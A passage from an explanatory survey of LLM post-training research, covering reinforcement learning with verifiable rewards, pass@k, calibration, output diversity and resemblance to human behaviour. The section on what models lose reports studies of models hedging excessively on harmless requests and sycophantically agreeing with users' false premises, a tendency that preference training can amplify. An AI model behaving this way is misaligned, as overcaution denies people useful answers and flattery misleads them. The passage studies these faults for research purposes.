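The new measure resolves the apparent conflict between LIMA and Raghavendra and colleagues. A little information can improve a score a lot, but the last few points take much more. With Olmo3-32B, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for 72.2% on GSM8K. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and even the longest programs did not do substantially better. Whether a few examples are enough therefore depends on the target score.

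It also puts prompts, training examples and added weights on the same scale. Prompts gave the best results among the shortest programs, training examples among those of medium length, and added weights among the longest. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also tried Chen and colleagues' method, which retrains only the output layer, on Olmo3-7B, and the resulting program was neither short nor accurate. They see no reason to limit the term "superficial" to what the output layer can learn.

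The short programs are firmer evidence than the long ones. Finding a 4,358-bit program proves that one that short exists, but the 5 million bits reported for the pretrained Olmo3-7B is only the length of the shortest program the researchers found that did as well. A shorter one may exist, so post-training may have reduced the true length by less than the table suggests.

The definition measures how much information it takes to get good performance from a model, which leaves mostly unanswered whether the model already had the skill. The researchers don't say how short a program must be, or how high a score, for an adaptation to count as superficial. They also can't measure $C(T_\delta)$, the task's complexity without a model, so they can't calculate how much of the information about a task the pretrained model supplies.

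A program's length is a poor guide to how much human supervision a developer needs, because the measure counts only the finished program, and finding it can take a great deal of data. For maths, the researchers could use 395,000 training examples to produce the weights or choose the examples that a program contained.

The measure is a better guide to usability. The base Olmo3-32B could solve most of the GSM8K problems with half a kilobyte of help, but someone who only types in a problem doesn't provide it. Post-training puts that help into the weights, which makes the model more usable whether or not it already had the skill.

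## Can large-scale reinforcement learning add new abilities?

A thousand demonstrations were enough to make LIMA answer most requests politely, but getting a model to solve long problems can take far more training. Yue, Chen and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model write about 460,000 solutions to 2,000 maths problems during reinforcement learning (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, 2025). Similar training of a 32-billion-parameter model took over two weeks on 32 graphics processors (Wen, Liu and colleagues, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, 2025).

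People contributed much less than these figures suggest, because the training needed only the problems and their correct answers. A little human supervision, combined with a lot of computation, might therefore be enough for reasoning too. Researchers disagree about whether the computation gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only adds reliability, Altman's suggestion that the model already had the capability would hold even for hard problems.

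### Rewards from an automatic check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the automatic check gives each response a reward of 1 for success, such as the right final answer to a maths problem, and 0 for failure. Many developers use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, response $i$ gets the score

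$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. If only one is correct, it scores 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all eight fail, every score is zero, so a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

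A human rater can pick the better of two wrong answers, so comparisons can guide a model that never succeeds, while a pass-or-fail check gives every failure the same score. But a rater may also prefer a polished wrong answer, which the check would reject. The check works only for tasks with verifiable results, such as mathematics and competitive programming. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes this as a fundamental constraint on the method.

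### One success in many attempts

To find out whether a model could already solve a problem before training, researchers use pass@k, the general form of the pass@8 measure described earlier. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has about a 99% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, since $1 - 0.98^{256} \approx 0.994$. In that sense it has the ability to solve the problem, but it is of little use to someone who asks once, because the answer will be wrong 98% of the time. Someone who asked 256 times would get about five right answers and 250 wrong ones, and would still have to work out which were right.

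Since nobody knows $p$ exactly, researchers draw $n$ responses, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate what share of all possible sets of $k$ responses would include a correct one:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

They then average the result over all the problems in a test. The ranking of two models by this average can reverse as $k$ grows. Suppose an erratic model has a 2% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while a steady model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The steady model leads 60% to 2% with one attempt per problem, but the erratic model leads 99% to 60% with 256.

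### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning. They tested models with up to 32 billion parameters on maths, programming and questions about images. For maths, they compared base models with versions trained directly from them, gave both the same prompt without solved examples, and sampled up to 1,024 responses per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew.

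The training run on 2,000 problems shows the two measures moving apart. The new problems come from the same collection, Omni-MATH, but the model did not train on them:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | New problems, pass@1 (%) | New problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
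| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On new problems, single-attempt accuracy rose mostly in the first 150 training steps, while accuracy with 256 attempts fell mostly after that.

A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Results for code were similar, although the starting model in that test was already an assistant. It solved 23 of about 50 programming problems, and its trained version solved 20, including one the starting model had missed.

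Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, with the base model as the upper limit. The reweighting formula would predict this. Imitation exceeded that limit in their tests, where a model fine-tuned on long solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model however many attempts each was given. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance across the models they tested, where more questions lost a verified success after training than gained one.

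A model may still be able to solve a problem that drops out of the count. If its chance of solving the problem is one in a thousand, 256 attempts will all fail 77% of the time. Pass@256 therefore measures what a model can solve in a large but limited number of attempts.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone who guessed at random 1,024 times would have a 64% chance of being right at least once, so a base model's high score at large $k$ could partly be luck.

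Wen and colleagues therefore counted a success only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained version stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training cutoff, so it can't have memorised them. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

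They also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does, sound solutions earn above-average rewards, and training makes them more common even though nobody grades the reasoning.

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky guesses by reading every solution that ended in the right answer for the AIME 2024 problems that each model solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. The sample is tiny, but guessing can't explain the programming results either, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. Guessing probably inflates base models' maths scores but doesn't explain the whole effect.

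### Longer training

Yue and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see new abilities. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment with prolonged reinforcement learning, as evidence that training can extend what a model solves. The gains they mention were on two-dimensional letter puzzles that the base model did poorly on. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that each side is right about a different phase of training. On this account, early training favours solutions the model already tends to find, which can narrow its range, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it. In the Omni-MATH run, pass@256 was still falling after 450 steps, so any widening would have to come later.

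More steps of the same training may not be the best remedy. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. But the model stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly cancelled the gain, so the total can fall even when the model solves new problems. When the researchers limited training to the problems with the lowest success rate, pass@256 rose above the base model's.

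### Better sampling without training

If training only reweights what a base model can already write, a better way of choosing responses might achieve the same thing. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by raising the probability of each whole response to a power:

$$p_{\text{power}}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 4$$

Lowering the temperature applies the power to each token separately, which can favor different responses than applying it to whole responses. Suppose a model can give four solutions. One starts with A and has a probability of 40%, and three start with B and have a probability of 20% each. With a power of 2, the token-by-token method gives A a weight of $0.4^2 = 0.16$ and B a weight of $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so B is the more likely opening. Applying the power to whole responses still gives A a weight of 0.16 but gives B only $3 \times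 0.2^2 = 0.12$, so A becomes more likely.

No software can list every possible response, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The software writes a passage, goes back to a random point and rewrites the text from there. It then keeps one of the two versions, with a bias towards the more probable one, and repeats this ten times for each block of 192 tokens. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

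| Method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval, code (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 1.6 |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 2.1 |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on maths | 78.5 | 53.7 | 2.4 |

On MATH500, lowering the temperature alone improved accuracy two-thirds as much as reinforcement learning did. Power sampling improved it 87% as much, but used about 8.8 times as many tokens per answer. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a method that is about as accurate as power sampling and 7 to 40 times faster.

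Power sampling did not work as well on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 120 AIME problems, on which reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3%. On the 2024 and 2025 exams, power sampling was no better overall than always choosing the most likely token. With power sampling, 22.4% of responses also had no final answer within the 8,192-token limit, compared with 12.2% for standard sampling.

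They then let the base model write but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain, much as in the Qwen Pilot Team's experiment. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often writes "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write it at predetermined kinds of positions lowered accuracy to 4.5%. Training had evidently taught the model more than a few useful phrases, perhaps including when to check its work. Yet with 256 attempts, the base and trained models tied at about 61%.

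### Tasks the starting model never solves

Sun and colleagues looked for a task that the model never solved, so that reinforcement learning would have no successful answers to make more likely. They invented a small programming language, based on a 2010 video game, for building factories that sort robots by their coloured tape. In one family of problems, the program must recognise tapes that contain a particular sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which had already been fine-tuned as an assistant, solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

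Rewarding only complete solutions produced no progress, because every attempt failed. The researchers began instead by rewarding the share of tests that each program passed. When complete solutions appeared, in fewer than 1% of attempts, the researchers switched to a pass-or-fail reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The original success rate may not have been exactly zero, but 128 failures on each of 100 test problems would put the average below about 0.03%. At that rate, ordinary reinforcement learning would have very few successes to reward.

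The recipe failed on a harder family of factory problems, where performance stayed at zero even with partial credit. In another experiment, a model trained to simulate bouncing balls solved 60–70% of some problems that combined skills it had practised separately, but almost none that needed a qualitatively different approach. In the maths tests in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two skills usually failed when a problem needed both.

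Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning needs something to start from. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's skill from two-part problems to problems with three to five parts, but only if the earlier demonstrations had included two-part problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used small hints from a teacher model to produce the first successes. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found real gains at pass@128 only when pretraining had not covered the task heavily and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining does cover standard maths and coding tests heavily, which may be why base models catch up on them.

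A new ability can also come from making old ones more reliable. Errors compound over a chain of reasoning as they do over a long reply, an effect that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls the "Multiplicative Barrier". If a problem takes 50 steps and the model has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it solves the problem about once in 70,000 attempts, so the solution is out of reach in practice even though the model can do every step. At 99% per step, it solves the problem 61% of the time.

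### Long agent tasks

An agent works in turns, taking an action such as a search and using the result to choose the next one. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter assistant to answer questions by searching. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original missed and missed one that the original solved. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 22% of the time, so this is weak evidence of new ability. Fine-tuning on demonstrations for the same training questions reduced the number solved from 77 to 73.

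Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found larger gains, but only when the agent had enough turns. The table gives the share of tasks that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in eight attempts:

| Task | Quarter of the turns, before training | Quarter of the turns, after | All turns, before training | All turns, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
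| FrozenLake, a navigation puzzle | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| Programming | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| Using tools | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| Database queries | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

From the same position, the trained model chose the better next action in only 46.8% of programming cases and 42.8% of navigation cases. After the researchers inserted a mistake, it chose the better action in about two-thirds of cases. Training had mainly taught it to recover from errors, which takes extra turns and doesn't help if the error can't be undone. Varying the turn limit during training largely fixed its weakness at short turn limits.

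### What a dependable answer is worth

Whether an ability is new matters little to someone who asks once. In the Omni-MATH run, the chance of solving a new problem in one attempt rose from 10% to 28%. The five points lost at 256 attempts would matter mainly to software that can check answers and keep trying. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes this point about search and agents, since repeated attempts help most on problems that a model solves only occasionally.

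However, a model that is reliable at maths isn't necessarily a usable assistant. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 78.5% of MATH500 problems but won only 2.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval's everyday requests.

Most of the maths results can fairly be described as reinforcement learning turning rare successes into dependable ones. That description does not fit the robot factories, where asking the starting model again would not have produced a success. It is also incomplete for long agent tasks, where a model has to notice and recover from its own mistakes to produce anything useful.

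## What does a model lose when it becomes an assistant?

A model's probabilities add up to one, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely. Much of what post-training makes less likely is worthless, such as the extra questions a base model adds after a question, but some of it can be text that people want.

### Scores on standard tests

When Ouyang and colleagues first applied RLHF to GPT-3, its scores fell on several standard tests. SQuAD asks questions about a paragraph, and DROP asks for simple calculations from a passage, such as which age group in a city was the second largest. A third test was translation from French to English. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models, with solved examples in the prompt:

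| Test | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | Ordinary RLHF | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax". They worried that large losses would give people a reason to use unaligned models that were more capable.

InstructGPT did better than ordinary RLHF because the researchers went on training it to predict pretraining text at the same time. This added a third term to the RLHF objective given earlier:

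$$\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage from GPT-3's pretraining data, and $\gamma$, set to 27.8, is the weight given to predicting it. They used eight pretraining examples for every response the model generated, which doubled the training time. Raters liked the resulting model about as much as the one without the extra term.

Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1 under ordinary RLHF, and the repair raised it only to 15.2. Most of the fall came from training on demonstrations, which had already lowered the score to 15.8. Answer format may also explain some of the fall, because the test measures how closely an answer matches a reference of a few words, so a full sentence loses marks.

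Strengthening the KL penalty was not an adequate substitute for mixing in pretraining text. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. One likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's responses to the training prompts, so it does little to protect abilities those prompts seldom require. Pretraining text requires a much wider range of abilities.

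Losses like these aren't inevitable. As described earlier, GPT-4's average exam score was almost the same before and after RLHF.

### Direct answers

Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3's answer was that the cannonball would bounce off because a pumpkin is a strong magnet. InstructGPT's answer began with the claim that there was "no way to accurately predict" the result, then listed factors such as the cannonball's size and the pumpkin's material, and gave several possible outcomes, from knocking the pumpkin over to obliterating it. The researchers thought the pumpkin would very likely explode.

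The researchers suspect that this hedging comes partly from their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what a model knows. Raters may have preferred cautious responses even to easy questions, and the reward model learned that preference. They expect that training examples aimed at this fault would greatly reduce it. OpenAI had not eliminated it by the next generation. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says that RLHF can leave a model "excessively hedging" on harmless requests.

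Caution makes answers more accurate but less informative. On TruthfulQA, 71% of the largest InstructGPT's answers were true, and nearly all of those were also informative. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" unless it was completely certain, the model gave true answers 82% of the time, but only 49% of its answers were both true and informative, so about a third were true but of no use to the person asking.

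### Agreement with a mistaken user

InstructGPT could also be too accommodating. It accepted the premise that people need to eat socks after meditating, although OpenAI had told raters that a good response corrects a false premise, using the example of a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to correct them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* also says that GPT-4 could accept obviously false statements from a user.

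Preference data can also reward agreement directly. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's collection of votes on chatbot answers, lists sycophancy among the well-documented biases of such data. Even a slight bias can have a large effect. Suppose raters prefer a reply that agrees with a mistaken user over an equally polished correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.2. At $\beta = 0.1$, fully optimizing the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of agreeing by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4, so a model that wrongly agreed 10% of the time would do so 45% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, but it still makes the model more likely to agree.

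The Olmo 3 experiment described earlier is the clearest evidence that the data matter, because the same training method led to more or less sycophancy depending on the preference pairs.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases in reward models to patterns in their training data, and says ordinary RLHF can magnify them. It proposes adding pairs in which the response a bias favors is explicitly marked as worse, which requires someone to have noticed the bias first.

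### Knowing how likely an answer is to be right

Post-training tends to make the probabilities a model assigns to its answers too confident, even though InstructGPT hedged in words. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are correct. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* shows that the base model was highly calibrated on part of MMLU and that post-training made it much less so.

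The same thing happens in newer models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions on MMLU. They sorted the probabilities each model gave to the answer options into ten bands and calculated the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\big|$$

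Band $m$ contains $n_m$ of the $N$ probabilities. A model that was always 90% confident and right 70% of the time would have an error of 20 percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3 | 24.2 |
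| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3 | 24.5 |

In every pair, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than the base model but less well calibrated. Average calibration error rose by 15.8 points. Removing the chat template lowered it by only 2.7 points, so most of the increase came from the training itself.

The researchers also found that models express more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher for the assistant's answer, depending on how they asked. When they instead showed fine-tuned models their own answers as if the user had written them, the models became better calibrated without any retraining, though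 still not as well calibrated as the base models.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for why base models are calibrated in the first place. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives 70% to one that is right only 60% of the time. Its average loss in pretraining is

$$-0.6 \log 0.7 - 0.4 \log 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

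If the model lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. Pretraining should produce easy improvements like this, provided the model can estimate its confidence before it starts to answer.

A reward for correct answers, by contrast, is highest when the model puts all its probability on the likeliest answer. In the same example, a model that always gives the likelier answer is right 60% of the time. One that gives each answer as often as it is correct is right only 52% of the time, since $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$.

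To test their theory, Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered straight away. The DPO-trained version of Mistral-7B was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. Base models also became miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step about maths, presumably because they couldn't predict their final answers before working through the problems.

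However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) reports that SFT makes models overconfident on MMLU. The two results are compatible, because the theory predicts calibration only on questions similar to the training data. The paper's remedy, label smoothing, trains the model to assign a little probability to tokens other than the one in the example. This reduced calibration error with a negligible effect on accuracy. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) instead uses the model's own confidence as a reward, and reports better calibration without a loss of accuracy.

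Developers may have had little reason to use such methods. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give no points for either "I don't know" or a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain.

### Variety

A person who asks an assistant for ten stories may get much the same story ten times. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces this loss of variety through 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, maths, stories and questions about values. Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt. The researchers converted each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between responses.

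They followed two main versions through the same three stages: Instruct, discussed earlier, and Think, which reasons at length before answering. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

Both versions went through the same stages, so the method alone can't explain why they lost variety at different points. Karouzos and colleagues point to the data. Two teacher models wrote the Think version's demonstrations, while the Instruct version's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the Instruct version started from the Think version's SFT model and regained some of the variety that model had lost.

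Both versions still ended up with about the same variety. The researchers therefore think that broader data can slow the loss, but that keeping more variety in the end probably requires a different training algorithm. Six other versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning and kept 93% of the variety on average, but they were much less accurate.

The trained models' vocabulary was at least as varied as the base model's, but they used different words to express similar content. Turning off the Think version's reasoning didn't restore the variety in content, so the loss must be in the weights.

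Results from other studies differ on which stage reduces variety the most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After that training, the answers to between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions all had the same meaning. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured how predictable models' short stories were to an unrelated base model. Stories from Zephyr, a model based on Mistral-7B, became 24.9% less surprising per token after SFT and barely changed after DPO. For OLMo 2, the drop after SFT was 9.2%. Such differences are to be expected if the data largely determine when the loss happens, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest.

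Raters may also contribute. Nik Khah and Bahreini report that Zhang et al. (2025) found a bias towards familiar text in human preference data, which they named "typicality bias". If raters lean towards the more conventional of two equally good stories, preference training will make conventional stories more common, much as a slight bias towards agreement makes a model more sycophantic.

AI judges that have been through the same kind of training could make this worse if the training strengthens their preference for predictable stories. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by having each version of the two models choose between pairs of stories. Training made the models' own stories more predictable but had no detectable effect on how strongly they preferred predictable stories as judges. With only ten story prompts and models of 7 billion parameters, the study could have missed a small effect.

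Size makes the loss worse. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, asked Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters for stories beginning "Once upon a time". An AI judge labelled eight features of each story, such as its location and the main character's name. If $p_i$ is the share of stories with label $i$, the variety of a feature is its entropy:

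$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

The entropy is zero if every story takes place in a forest, and it rises as the stories spread over more places. Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but when fine-tuned models were asked directly for a story, the larger ones wrote less varied stories. Asking the fine-tuned models for several different stories at once increased the variety, though their stories were still less varied than the base models' stories.

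Springer and colleagues attribute this loss of variety to narrow training data, which SFT teaches the model to copy. Larger models fit the data more closely, and models with a closer fit wrote less varied stories. Adding more examples also reduced variety. By this account, a larger model loses more variety because it is better at learning what the examples have in common.

Their remedy begins in pretraining, where they put a short description before each document, covering details such as its topic and the people in it. Post-training then teaches the model to write good responses that match a description, but not which descriptions to choose. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates a description with the variety it learned in pretraining, then writes a story to match. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety. A developer can't simply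 add this step to a finished base model, because the descriptions have to be in the pretraining data.

### Resemblance to people

A base model learns from text that people wrote, including their mistakes, while an assistant learns to give good answers. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well each kind of model predicts what people do. They assembled Psych-201, which contains transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. In one experiment, people pressed one key if they thought a string of letters was an English word and another if they didn't. One participant correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but wrongly rejected "seaplane". To predict people well, a model has to give such errors a realistic probability.

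The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it assigned to the person's actual response. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small by the usual standards, but they are growing. For the instruction-tuned Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

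Post-trained models' top guesses matched people's responses less often than before, so overconfidence doesn't fully explain the difference. Greater certainty alone wouldn't have changed how often they matched. The gap was largest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models capture the mental shortcuts and biases in human reasoning, and that training for correct answers overwrites them.

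Telling a model details such as the participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference to its predictions, but training on human behaviour improved them. Centaur, a model that researchers had fine-tuned on some of the experiments, predicted responses in new experiments 0.28 standard deviations better. So although training a model to be a good assistant tends to make it less like people, post-training doesn't have to have that effect.

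Assistants' writing is also easier to recognise as a machine's. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had base models and their post-trained versions continue the openings of news articles, college essays, stories, opinion pieces and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original. Pangram, the most accurate AI-text detector they tested, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. Another detector, GPTZero, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

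A second measure gave the same order as the detectors. In all five genres, human writing shared the longest runs of words with a large collection of pre-2023 text, followed by the base models' writing and then the assistants'. This second measure is useful because the detectors may have been trained mostly on assistants' writing, so they could miss a base model's text even if it didn't resemble a person's. The researchers had also removed incoherent base-model texts first, so these figures describe only the base models' more coherent writing.

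### When a base model is the better tool

These losses matter most when someone wants a realistic range of texts instead of one good answer. Researchers who simulate participants in a psychology experiment usually choose an assistant because it is easier to use, but Binz and colleagues' results favour a base model, or better still a model trained on human behaviour. A base model is also a good choice for continuing writing in its author's style, or for producing many different drafts if someone will discard the bad ones.

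The case for using a base model is weaker for confidence estimates. Its probabilities are more informative for software that selects which answers a person should check, but every fine-tuned model in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' main comparison was more accurate. Using the fine-tuned model and correcting for its overconfidence may work better than giving up that accuracy.

A base model may also be useful for repeated attempts at a problem. On GSM8K's maths problems, the base Olmo 3 answered 56% correctly on a single attempt, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised this by 24 points. The Think version gained only 0.4 points this way, because its answers were nearly always the same. But it got 93% right on a single attempt, which was still better than the base model did with 16. As noted earlier, extra attempts help more on harder problems whose answers software can check.

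### How much narrowing does an assistant need?

A base model's variety includes wrong answers, so an assistant has to give up some variety to be dependable. About half of the base Olmo 3's 16 answers to a typical GSM8K problem were wrong, compared with about one in 16 for the trained versions. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct responses only, to separate the loss of errors from the loss of correct alternatives. If the loss of variety disappeared in this second measurement, training had mainly removed mistakes.

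How much of the loss remained depended on the task. On HumanEval, a coding test, less than 10% remained, although the correct programs became more alike in structure. The figure was 38% on MBPP, another coding test, and 57–64% on maths. On IFEval, where many different responses can satisfy the same instructions, 83% remained, so most of the responses lost there were acceptable.

Losing alternative correct solutions to a maths problem matters little to most people, but losing variety matters more for stories and contested questions. The researchers estimated that the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, compared with about 2.6 for the trained models. An AI judge still preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time, so someone who wants one story is better off with the assistant. The loss matters when many people ask and get similar stories. On a set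 of questions about values, the Think version lost 78% of the base model's variety, and the researchers warn that this could impose a single perspective where people reasonably disagree.

Narrowing also makes a model's mistakes more consistent. On TruthfulQA, taking the most common of 16 answers made every model less accurate than taking a single answer, because the models kept giving the misconception each question was designed to draw out. Someone who checks an answer by asking such a model again is likely to get the same mistake.
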